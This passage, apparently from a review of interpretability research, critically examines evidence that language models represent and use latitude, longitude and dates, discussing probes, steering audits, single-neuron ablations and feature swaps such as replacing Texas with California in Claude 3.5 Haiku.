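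If latitude and longitude change together, the subspace may encode location, but the experimenter can't call it a latitude subspace. The subspaces had between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, so the scores are not evidence for a single latitude direction.

A low Iso score isn't always evidence against a spatial interpretation. If an experimenter moves Oslo's latitude 30 degrees south, a model that infers countries from coordinates should stop placing it in Norway, but RAVEL would score that as a failure. The fairest attributes to hold fixed are those that don't follow from location, such as the number of letters in the city's name.

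Later work has improved the scores, mostly with supervised methods. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens to patch and which subspace to patch them in. On cities in Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored 70.8 on Cause and 93.9 on Iso, compared with 55.8 and 77.9 for MDAS. It learned very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, which is consistent with the earlier difficulty in separating them.

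Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a powerful method may insert new information instead of finding what the model uses. For instance, the second network could have detected which attribute the prompt was about and made an effective edit only when that attribute was the target. It would then have scored well on both measures without finding a separate subspace for any attribute. They prevented this by hiding that part of the prompt from the second network.

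Sparse autoencoder features have done less well. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to separate country from continent with three autoencoders. Only one did as well as individual neurons, and none matched DAS. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the comparison on two newer models for country, continent and language. The answer should change in half of their test cases and stay the same in the other half, so doing nothing would again score about 50 per cent. At the best layer of Gemma-2, DAS scored 85 per cent for continent and 67 for country, while autoencoder features scored 72 and 56. Across the tasks in *MIB*, autoencoder features were generally no better than the individual entries of the activation vector. Autoencoders trained with a newer method, *C2R* (2026), scored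 about the same on RAVEL as their baseline.

### An audit of steering in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited several claims of this kind in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they steered models towards concepts such as Paris. They averaged a model's activations on sentences about Paris, subtracted its average activations on neutral sentences, and added the difference to its activations on other prompts.

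Steering seemed to work better in larger models when tested with a common procedure. Wu, Zhao and Chen traced this to the procedure, which measured strength in raw activation units, scored only the probability of the first target token, and used the same layer and strength for every model. In the Qwen3 models, one raw unit of steering moved the residual stream by 12 to 27 per cent of its length, with no clear relation to model size.

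They replaced the raw units with a fraction $c$ of the residual stream's length,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the concept's direction. They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others. They also required three results before counting a concept as steerable: the Paris direction had to favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. They compared the scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts.

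After these corrections, steering still had a significant effect in models of every size. The effect no longer grew significantly with model size, although the estimate (0.31 per doubling, 95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.73) is compatible with a moderate increase. Wu, Zhao and Chen write that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. Their breakdown supports this only for the scoring method, because all four combinations in it use the improved score.

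Other findings were mixed. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of 45 cities in all 17 models, with an $R^2$ between 0.43 and 0.68, compared with almost zero for shuffled labels. Ablating neurons selective for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating neurons selective for English harmed English more than Chinese in only five. The pattern changed again when the researchers selected neurons by activity rather than by estimated effect on the loss. Fixing the activation of the single neurons most selective for a concept degraded the output without producing the concept.

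The audit gives only limited support for spatial claims. The map result concerns only decoding. The steering result passes a good control for general damage, but the target words for Paris were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", so it can't distinguish an effect specific to the city from an effect on its country, its language or a set of associated words. In one example, moderate steering turned a story about a garden into one about a Parisian street, and stronger steering made the model repeat "Parisian" over and over. Wu, Zhao and Chen list an evaluation that doesn't depend on particular words as one of the improvements still to make.

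### A complete design for a latitude neuron

This example reuses the invented neuron with an activation of 3.4 for Oslo and 3.0 for Rome, and adds an activation of 3.6 for Tromsø. The hypothesis is that the neuron encodes latitude and that the model uses it to answer questions that depend on latitude. The experimenter selects the neuron on one set of cities and runs the tests on others, including the four below.

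In the main prompts, the experimenter asks the model for the city's latitude and for its hours of daylight on the shortest day of the year. Daylight is a good choice because it depends on latitude and the date, and hardly at all on country or climate. It also falls as the latitude figure rises. Oslo, at about 60 degrees north, has about six hours, while in Tromsø, at about 70, the sun doesn't rise. An edit that merely promotes large numbers would instead raise both answers. The experimenter repeats the prompts in paraphrase and in other languages, adds a version in which the model answers "A" for under three hours and "B" for more, and later swaps the letters.

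The interventions are mean ablation and two patches. Patching Tromsø's value into Oslo changes the latitude but keeps the country the same. Patching Chicago's value into Rome changes the country but keeps the latitude at about 41.9 degrees north.

For the damage control, the experimenter shifts 100 other neurons in the same layer, one at a time, including some that respond to a city's population. If the patch changes the latitude neuron by $\Delta h$, then neuron $j$ changes by

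$$\Delta h_j = \Delta h \,\frac{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out},j}\|}$$

so that every edit moves the residual stream by the same distance. The experimenter also measures the loss on non-spatial text and asks about each city's language, its country and the number of letters in its name.

| Test | Latitude | General damage | Word promotion | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø's value into Oslo, latitude in figures | Rises from 60 to about 70 | Errors in no consistent direction | May rise, if the neuron promotes large numbers | No change |
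| Same patch, midwinter daylight | Falls from six hours to none | Errors in no consistent direction | Rises or stays the same | No change |
| Same patch, answers coded as letters | Letter changes and follows the swap | Errors unrelated to the code | Effect does not follow the swap | No change |
| Chicago's value into Rome, country and language | No change | Possible errors | No consistent change | May become American and English |
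| Equal shifts of other neurons | Much weaker effect on latitude and daylight | Similar errors | Much weaker effect on the promoted words | Much weaker effect on country |
| Mean ablation, loss on non-spatial text | Little change | Rises widely | Rises mainly where the promoted words are due | Little change, except where countries matter |

If the Tromsø patch changes nothing, the latitude hypothesis could still be true of a larger group of neurons, since others may carry the same information. The experimenter would patch the whole group at once, or the latitude direction at that layer, and rerun the same prompts and controls.

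## The space neurons and time neurons of Llama-2

The latitude neuron in that design is hypothetical, but Gurnee and Tegmark found real candidates. After fitting their probes, they searched Llama-2 for single neurons that track where places are or when things happened. They then switched off four of these neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) and steered one.

### The search

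Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the direction that their probe had found.

If a neuron's input weights point in the same direction as the probe, the neuron computes roughly what the probe computes, so its activation depends on the latitude encoded in the residual stream. If its output weights point in that direction, its activity raises or lowers the latitude that a probe would decode afterwards. Only a match with the input weights means that the model reads latitude, because a neuron could write a latitude that no later layer reads.

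Some similarity between a neuron's weights and the probe's direction will occur by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, so with two weight vectors per neuron, the best of 700,000 random vectors would reach nearly 0.08. A cosine of 0.2 would be far more than chance would produce, but only 4 per cent of the squared length of that neuron's weights would lie along the probe's direction, and the other 96 per cent could respond to anything.

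Gurnee and Tegmark therefore checked the best matches against the true coordinates. They projected the activations for place names onto each neuron's weights, and the projections tracked the places' real locations closely enough that a single neuron was a fairly good probe. This held for every type of place in their data, even though a model could use one latitude direction for cities and another for natural landmarks. Their trained probes also largely generalized across types of place. When they left a whole type out of the training data for the 7B model's probes, the average proximity error rose only from 0.120 to 0.151, where chance is 0.5.

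Gurnee and Tegmark found the time neurons with the same search, using dates instead of coordinates. They used the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and *New York Times* headlines. A title such as "Stephen King's It" contains no date, so the model has to supply one from what it learned in training. The time neuron that they later steered had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates.

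This check does not fully capture the neuron's behaviour, because the projection onto the input weights leaves out the gate. If the projection is 3 and the gate's input is 2, the activation is about 5.3. If the projection is still 3 but the gate's input is −6, the activation is about −0.04, so the neuron writes almost nothing even if its input weights track latitude well.

The search can also miss neurons. In their audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found only ones whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number. When they used a criterion that allowed other shapes, they found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. A search based on a linear probe would probably also miss a neuron that is active only around 40 degrees north.

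### Setting one neuron to zero

For the ablations, Gurnee and Tegmark ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about places and about contemporary art and entertainment, and recorded the loss. They ran it again with one neuron's activation held at zero and listed the ten contexts where the loss on the next token had risen most. They did this for two space neurons and two time neurons. In the table, L20.7573 means neuron 7573 in layer 20, and the last column gives the loss increases as probability ratios.

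| Neuron | True next tokens in the ten contexts | Loss increase | Probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | Seven climate codes, "March", two digits of temperatures | 1.76 to 2.11 | 5.8 to 8.2 |
| L20.7423 (space) | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", "I", two digits of years | 1.07 to 1.97 | 2.9 to 7.2 |
| L18.9387 (time) | Nine beginnings of titles, one initial | 1.25 to 2.25 | 3.5 to 9.5 |
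| L19.3610 (time) | Seven pieces of titles, two digits of years, part of a name | 0.81 to 1.08 | 2.2 to 3.0 |

The codes in the first row belong to the Köppen classification, which sorts climates by temperature and rainfall. "Aw" stands for tropical savanna and "Am" for tropical monsoon. The largest increase, 2.107, came after "Bom Jesus has a rather dry tropical savanna climate (Köppen", where the true token is "Aw". Since $e^{2.107} \approx 8.2$, the ablation cut the probability of "Aw" to about an eighth of its original value.

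That is a large effect for one neuron out of 350,000. But the sentence about Bom Jesus contains the words "tropical savanna", and a model can turn those words into "Aw" without any information about where Bom Jesus is. The word "tropical" appears in the printed text before six of the seven codes. The remaining three contexts concern temperatures or the dry season. A neuron that responds to descriptions of tropical climates would produce this list just as well as one that encodes latitude.

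The latitude and tropical-climate readings of L20.7573 make different predictions for the southern hemisphere. If the neuron encodes latitude, its activation should be near one extreme for Hobart in Tasmania, near the other for Oslo, and in between for Goroka, a town in tropical Papua New Guinea that appears in one of the ten contexts. A tropical-climate neuron would respond to Goroka and have similar activations for Hobart and Oslo. Because most of the world's well-documented places are in the northern hemisphere, a correlation over the whole dataset could hide this difference.

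For L20.7423, the largest increase came after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the true token is "Europe". All five contexts that end in "Europe" describe something as the oldest, highest or largest in Europe, or nearly so. One of them is about Tenerife, which lies off the coast of Africa but belongs to Spain, so its place in Europe depends more on politics than on coordinates. The neuron may encode whether a place belongs to Europe, or it may just promote the word "Europe".

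Gurnee and Tegmark list only the true token and the increase in loss, so we can't tell which words gained the probability that "Europe" lost. If it went to "Asia", the ablated model had lost the information about where Etna is. If it went to "Italy" or "the world", the model still had that information, and only the scope of the comparison had changed.

Neither time neuron mainly affected dates. None of the true tokens for L18.9387 is part of a year. Nine are the beginnings of song or album titles, and seven of the ten contexts mention a date between 1991 and 1993. A date helps predict a title, since a singer has many albums and the year narrows the choice. These examples therefore fit a time neuron, but they would also fit a neuron for pop music of the early 1990s.

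The ten contexts are also less independent than they look, because half of them probably concern two albums. Three introduce the second, third and fourth singles, dated from November 1992 to June 1993, from an album whose title starts with "He". Two others introduce the third and fourth singles, dated February and May 1992, from an album whose title starts with "What".

L19.3610 had the weakest effects. Two of its contexts end partway through a written year, and in these the probability of the correct digit fell by factors of about 2.4 and 2.5.

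### Pinning a time neuron

Gurnee and Tegmark also steered the time neuron L19.3610. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt naming a famous song, film or book and its creator, followed by "was written in 19". Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token gives the decade, such as "6" for the 1960s. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token of the prompt, repeated this for a range of values, and did the same with nine other neurons in the layer for comparison. Fixing the time neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works.

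This is better evidence of use than the ablations provide, because the prompt fixes the question and the output is itself a date. Since there are ten possible digits, the experiment could in principle show that the neuron is sufficient to set the decade, rather than merely influencing it, if the predicted decade moves forward in order as the pinned value rises. However, three works is a small sample, and a change in the prediction somewhere along the range is a much weaker result than a steady progression through the decades.

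The nine comparison neurons are numbers 0 to 8 in the layer. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so this is a reasonable way to pick at random, but the neurons are not matched for the length of their output weights. None of them is known to encode anything related, such as the size of a number.

That omission matters because the neuron might promote high or low digits regardless of what they refer to. Wu, Zhao and Chen found at least one neuron strongly tuned to number size in every model they tested, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers held out from the selection. L19.3610 responds to titles that contain no digits, so it doesn't only detect digits in its input, but whether it promotes digits of any kind in the output is an open question. An experimenter could settle it by pinning the neuron during a prompt like "She lives in the house at number 19" and checking whether the next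 digit changes in the same way.

A later experiment on years shows why this control is worth running. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a small subspace that determines which verb tense a model uses after a given year. Replacing its value with the value from a prompt about another year shifted the tense to match that year. But the replacement also worked, with over 90 per cent accuracy in early layers, when the source prompt contained a four-digit number unrelated to time. It failed when the source contained no such number, so the subspace responds to anything that looks like a year.

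*The Other Mind* (2025) searches for temporal neurons by comparing each neuron's activation when a number from 1525 to 2524 serves as a year with its activation when the same number is just a number. A neuron counts as temporal only if the difference is more than two standard deviations and has the same sign for nearly all the years. Gurnee and Tegmark's search includes no equivalent comparison, for time or for space.

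They pinned no space neuron, so the steering evidence concerns only dates, and the evidence for the two space neurons comes only from the correlations and the ablations. An equivalent experiment for space would not have been hard to set up. One could pin L20.7573 at a series of values after "Köppen climate classification" and see whether the model's codes change from tropical through temperate to polar.

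### How strong the evidence is

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned spatial and temporal features and uses them. Their main reason is that the neurons, unlike a probe, were never fitted to coordinates supplied by experimenters. Training on next-token prediction alone produced weights that line up with latitude, which would be surprising if latitude didn't help with the predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark regard the probe's accuracy as an approximate upper limit on how well the model represents location, and the accuracy of the best single neuron as a lower limit.

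Another point in favour of these neurons is that, unlike a probe, they are part of the model. If a neuron's input weights match a direction, at least one component of the model responds to that direction, unless the neuron's gate stays shut.

I find this convincing evidence that the model learned something geographical, but less convincing evidence that it uses coordinates. The neurons were candidates because they resembled the probe, and the probe cannot fully separate latitude from features that vary with it. The ablations suggest what two of the neurons may respond to, and the simplest descriptions are "tropical climate" and "Europe". Both are geographical and would help the model predict Wikipedia text, but neither requires coordinates.

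The ablations are also hard to interpret because Gurnee and Tegmark list the ten contexts where removing each neuron raises the loss most. Any neuron that does anything has ten such contexts. In a million tokens, ten contexts with an increase of 2 would raise the average loss by only 0.00002, so the lists are compatible with a neuron that hardly matters overall. The paper reports no average effect, either for all the text or for sentences about places. It also reports no ablations of other neurons, which would show how often randomly chosen neurons produce equally coherent lists. I'd guess that quite a few do, since many neurons have a recognisable topic.

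Zero may also have been an abnormal value for some of these neurons, in which case part of the increase is damage that mean ablation would have avoided. This seems less worrying here than in other experiments, because general damage probably wouldn't be so concentrated on climate codes.

The lists do contain an informal control, because Gurnee and Tegmark ran all four neurons on the same mixture of text about places and entertainment. The contexts listed for the space neurons are about places and climates, apart from two that involve football, and those for the time neurons are about songs, films and other entertainment. Gurnee and Tegmark ranked the contexts by loss alone, so they did not choose this pattern. It is good evidence that the neurons are specific to a topic. Showing that they are specific to coordinates or dates would require a comparison within the topic, for instance between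 sentences about a town's latitude and sentences about its population.

Gurnee and Tegmark are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They expect superposition to spread spatial features over many neurons, which would make single neurons the wrong unit to study, and they write that they "barely scratched the surface" of how the model uses its representations of space and time. In preliminary experiments, their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps. This made causal tests difficult, because disrupting an answer that is already wrong shows little. The paper names causal tests as the natural next step.

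Their summary of the work also became milder. In *muddles about models*, Marcus quotes an earlier version, in which the results support the view that language models learn "literal world models". The abstract published at ICLR in 2024 says that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model" and that further investigation is needed. In the abstract of his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, Gurnee writes that the space and time neurons "reliably encode" coordinates, but he doesn't say there whether the models use them.

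### Neuron-level tests in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these ablations, or a test of single neurons for geographic coordinates in a newer model. Wu, Zhao and Chen confirmed that location is decodable in all 17 of their models but did not look for space neurons. *More than Correlation* (2023), which appeared soon after the original paper, concluded that language models use an internal model of space in geospatial tasks, but that claim is about the model's representation as a whole, not these four neurons.

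A replication in another model would need a new search, because there is no reason to expect neuron 7573 in layer 20 of a different network to do the same job. Gurnee's thesis reports that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons have a close counterpart when the same model is retrained from different random starting weights. The neurons found would also need to be checked on data that was not used to choose them. In one representative model, Wu, Zhao and Chen measured how well the neurons most selective for concepts such as Paris separated text about the concept from other text. The gap was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the neurons did no better than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

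The closest experiment in a newer model is in *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025), where Llama-3.1-8B steered an agent across a five-by-five grid to a goal, one move at a time. Each prompt gave the current positions in one of six formats, including coordinates, a drawn grid and prose. Martorell looked for units whose activations tracked the same quantity in all six formats, and found 448 for the agent's horizontal position and 258 for its vertical position. The activations of another 286 predicted whether the model's chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal. On questions unrelated to the grid task, these 286 units were also slightly more active when the question was about space.

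Silencing the 286 units at once had little effect. With positions given as coordinates, the model reached the goal in 55 per cent of trials, compared with 59 per cent when intact. With the position units silenced, it reached the goal in 62 per cent. The intact model had scored 66 per cent in an earlier run with the same format, so differences of this size probably reflect chance. Martorell then silenced every unit that predicted good moves in this one format, but these made up 59.7 per cent of all units, and without them the model could not produce a coherent answer.

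This result is compatible with the Llama-2 ablations, because Gurnee and Tegmark reported the ten worst cases for a single neuron, while Martorell reported the average success rate with hundreds of units silenced. Martorell's ablation might have had large effects at the worst-affected grid positions, and silencing L20.7573 might have had almost no effect on average across all the Wikipedia text. Martorell's average is more useful for judging whether units are necessary. It suggests that units chosen because they track position can be redundant even in large groups.

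*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports masking the neurons specific to one country's culture in models including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. This tended to lower the models' scores on related cultures as well. Related cultures are often neighbours, so the result might partly reflect location, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of location and culture.

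*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) ablates the neurons for each language or culture in turn and reports the change in perplexity, a measure based on average loss, on text from every culture. Testing L20.7423 this way would improve on the ten-context lists. An experimenter would ablate the neuron and report the average loss on sentences about places in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, with separate results for sentences that end in a continent's name. If the loss rose only where the next token was "Europe", the neuron would be promoting a word. If it also rose where the next token was a neighbouring country, a distance or a time zone, there would be much stronger evidence that the neuron represents location.

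## Changing the encoded location of a real place

The Llama-2 ablations removed a neuron's activity. A more demanding test is to give a real place a false location inside the model and check whether the model's answers change to match. Researchers have tried this by moving a city along a probe's coordinates, which changes its position on a continuous map, and by swapping the features for its state or country, which changes the named region it belongs to.

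Small edits can distinguish moving a place on a map from swapping its state for another. Fifty kilometres north of Dallas is still Texas, so a short move on a map should change the latitude that the model reports but not the state. A swap from Texas to California has no comparable small step.

### A city's coordinates in GPT-Neo

*More than Correlation*, by Yida Chen and four colleagues at Harvard, reports the earliest test with coordinates. It mainly studies GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023.

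Chen and colleagues fitted probes to the model's activations on the prompt "The latitude and longitude of … is", filled in with cities from 100 countries. They trained some of the probes to minimise the distance over the Earth's surface instead of the squared error in degrees. By that measure, 180 degrees east and west are the same place, so Davis's complaint about the break in longitude doesn't apply to these probes.

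To edit a city, they measured the probe's error $L$ on its activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and changed the vector in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \mathbf{h}_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}$$

Repeating this step moves the encoded position towards the true coordinates, and using a plus sign instead moves it away from them. If the experimenter measures the error against another city's coordinates, the same procedure moves the first city's encoded position towards the second city.

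They first tested these edits on a classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last-layer activations. Moving cities' encoded locations towards their true coordinates at an earlier layer raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and adding random noise made no difference. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the logits for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Buenos Aires is almost as far from Tokyo as a city can be, so the activations must have contained plenty of other information linking Tokyo to Japan.

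The classifier is a second probe. Because Chen and colleagues trained it to identify countries, it could detect any trace of the coordinates that reached the last layer, whether or not GPT-Neo's own output weights use it. The experiment shows that later layers carry the edit forward, but not whether the model uses the edit to generate text.

In the next-word test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a city and its administrative district, followed by "is located in the country of". They edited the layer 12 activation at the last token of the name, for 80 steps in either direction, then let the remaining layers run.

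| Measure | Moved towards the true coordinates | Moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | +0.18 | −49.6, to nearly zero |
| Right country among the top five (percentage points) | +0.35 | −69.8, to nearly zero |
| Mean change in the right country's logit | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 9.25 in the correct country's logit divides its odds by about 10,000, while a rise of 0.0118 raises them by about 1 per cent.

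### Why moving away had the larger effect

The drops in the table imply that the unedited model named the right country only about half the time. Supplying the right coordinates produced a net gain of less than one correction for every 200 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do. But if wrong coordinates had caused many of its mistakes, the right ones should have corrected a good share of them. Perhaps the probe's estimates were already accurate for most of these cities, or the model made its mistakes for other reasons.

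The editing procedure itself also produces an asymmetry. Take a linear probe $\mathbf{w}$ for latitude with error $e$ and loss $L = e^2$. Each step changes $\mathbf{h}$ by $2e\,\mathbf{w}$, so the error becomes

$$e_{t+1} = (1 \mp k)\,e_t, \qquad k = 2\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

with the minus sign for moves towards the truth. Suppose $k = 0.05$ and the probe starts 5 degrees out. After 80 steps towards the truth, the error is $0.95^{80} \times 5 \approx 0.1$ degrees, so the encoded latitude has moved by 4.9 degrees. After 80 steps away, it is $1.05^{80} \times 5 \approx 248$ degrees, which is not a latitude at all. A move towards the truth can only be as long as the initial error, but a move away can keep growing. The distance-based probe limits this, because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, though it still pushes each city towards the far side of the globe.

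Chen and colleagues interpret moving the encoded location away from the true one as removing spatial information, but the edit replaces the true location with a false and often extreme one. Accuracy could therefore collapse because the abnormal activation damages the model's processing. If the model instead used the false location, it would name a country there. They report how often the model named the right country, but not which countries it named instead, so the result shows that the edit influences the answer, but not that the encoded location is enough to determine it.

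A random control would help separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues used random noise with the classifier but report no such control for the next-word test. They repeated the moves towards the truth with 100 different seeds and found the small gains statistically significant, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gains. But we still don't know how much an equally large edit in an unrelated direction would have reduced accuracy.

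Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to swap facts inside Gemma-2-2B, such as the state that contains a city, and repeated each swap with the same number of random features from the same layers. In three of their four subject areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the targeted ones did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. These results suggest that it is much easier to stop a model from giving the right answer than to make it give a particular wrong one.

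The edit may also change more than location, as in the four-city example, where moving Rome along a latitude probe's direction changed its country code too. The next-word test outputs a country, so even a small disturbance of country features could account for the result. Chen and colleagues left tests on text unrelated to geography to future work, so they didn't check whether the edit was specific to space either.

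### Latitude and longitude in figures

Heinzerling and Inui asked for the coordinates themselves, which gives the output a continuous scale. They found their directions with partial least squares regression. For activations $X$, with one row per place, and answers $\mathbf{y}$, both shifted to have mean zero, the first direction is

$$\mathbf{u}_1 = \frac{X^\top \mathbf{y}}{\|X^\top \mathbf{y}\|}$$

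This is the direction whose projections have the largest covariance with the answers. The method then removes what this direction explains and repeats the calculation on the remainder. The answers in $\mathbf{y}$ came from the model rather than an atlas, so the directions predict the model's answer about a place even when that answer is wrong.

A few directions held most of the information. The table gives the best $R^2$ and the number of directions needed to reach 95 per cent of it.

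| Model | Latitude $R^2$ | Directions | Longitude $R^2$ | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 5 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 5 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 4 | 0.78 | 5 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.67 | 3 | 0.74 | 5 |

With shuffled answers or random activations, the regression found no predictive directions.

The rank correlation of 0.55 for longitude came from steering Llama 2 13B along one of these directions at a time. Heinzerling and Inui give no corresponding figure for latitude in their discussion. They suspect that editing one direction is too simple when several encode the property, since the other four or five still encode the original position.

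The edits also changed answers they weren't meant to change. Heinzerling and Inui steered along the directions for one property and asked about another, for example steering along birth year and asking for the year of death:

| Model | Mean correlation, intended property | Mean correlation, other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, a patch changed unrelated numbers almost as consistently as the number it targeted. In the 13B model, longitude's 0.55 is no higher than the average side effect, although the two may not be fully comparable. The paper gives a spread of only 0.07 around the 0.85, which is hard to reconcile with a property at 0.55.

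Some side effects are reasonable. A person's birth year limits the year of death, and more people live in the northern hemisphere, so latitude and population are correlated. But Heinzerling and Inui think the 7B model may use a shared scale from small to large, which it converts into a year, a height or a longitude depending on the question. Steering along such a scale would raise the stated latitude without changing the location the model encodes for the place.

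The order of words in the prompt makes this more likely. In "What is the latitude of Küsnacht?", the word "latitude" comes before the name, so the activation at "Küsnacht" may contain a partly computed answer as well as general information about the town. A better test would put the name first, edit the activation there, and then ask a question whose answer isn't a latitude, such as which of two cities is closer to the town.

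The choice of direction also affects how much the country code changes along with latitude. In the four-city example, latitude $s$ and the country code $c$ have a correlation of 0.96, so the first partial least squares direction weights them almost equally, in a ratio of 1 to 0.96. Moving Rome along this direction until $s$ reaches Tromsø's value changes $c$ from −1 to 1.06, slightly beyond Norway's value. With the ridge probe, $c$ moved only to 0.13. A direction chosen for covariance predicts latitude well because it uses everything that varies with latitude, but this also makes it poorly suited to changing latitude alone.

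### "Near" in place of a stated distance

De Sabbata and colleagues edited relative space, the position of one place with respect to another, by patching "near" into sentences that state a distance. They used 249 British towns, each with more than 50,000 inhabitants, and 20 distances from 5 to 1,000 miles. This gave 4,980 sentences, each patched at several tokens and layers.

Neither version has a single right answer, so De Sabbata and colleagues compared whole distributions over the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

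$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w} \qquad \text{effect} = D(p_{\text{distance}}\,\|\,p_{\text{near}}) - D(p_{\text{patched}}\,\|\,p_{\text{near}})$$

A positive effect means that the patch made the predictions more like those for "near". In a hypothetical case with two candidate cities, the closer city has a probability of 0.8 after the "near" sentence, 0.2 after the "two hundred miles" sentence, and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch reduces the divergence from 0.83 to 0.22, so the effect is 0.61.

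A patch's score can't exceed the starting divergence. If "a hundred miles" already gave the closer city a probability of 0.6, the starting divergence would be only 0.10, and even a perfect patch would score 0.10. De Sabbata and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the weak effects at "a hundred" and "a thousand miles", whose predictions were unusually similar to those for "near". It might also explain part of their main trend, stronger effects at longer distances, because predictions for a place hundreds of miles away can change more before they match those for a nearby one. Dividing each effect by its starting divergence would remove this advantage. The abstract presents the effects as a heat map without giving their sizes.

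The patch changes the distance given in the sentence but not the town's encoded location. It always writes in the same value, "near", so it can't show whether the predicted city moves gradually outwards as the encoded distance grows. Measuring how far each predicted city actually is from the town would be a more direct test, because the model would have to combine the distance with some knowledge of where the town is.

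### Texas replaced by California

The clearest example of redirecting a model's answer about a place comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

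To look for the intermediate step, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped those with related meanings under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". They chose the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

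They then intervened in Claude itself, inhibiting groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value, a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

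For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the corresponding "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Both the target and the answer were specific, so general damage is a much less likely explanation here than in the GPT-Neo test.

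Lindsey and colleagues' method fixes some of the activations before a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement between the traced graph and the intervention. They therefore give most weight to the final output, which isn't fixed. They also found that the model uses a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. This example is one of their successes, and they estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

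Like the Dallas experiment by Arora and colleagues, the swap shows that the model uses the identity of the state, but not that it uses coordinates. A list pairing each state with its capital would work just as well wherever the states were located. The features also have no obvious setting for Arizona or New Mexico, which lie between the two states. The sentence still contained "Dallas", with its location unedited, so the step that produces the capital evidently used the state features rather than the location of Dallas.

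Lindsey and colleagues found that places other than US states needed stronger injections to change the answer, and suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. This is easier to explain if the circuit is built to take a member of the category "US state" than if it is built to take a point on a map, because a foreign point would work as well as an American one.

### Swaps with more states and countries

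Birardi and Paulo tested the same kind of swap on all 50 states in Gemma-2-2B. For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, they suppressed features from one state's prompt and amplified those from the other's. The model then gave the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for matched random features. With a third set of features, chosen only for their large influence on the output, it gave the intended capital in 4.2 per cent.

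These figures count the best result for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and searched over strengths when the default failed. They gave the random features the same advantages, so the contrast is real. But some of the winning combinations included features for the target capital. Those edits inserted the answer directly, so their success is weak evidence that the model looked up the capital from the state.

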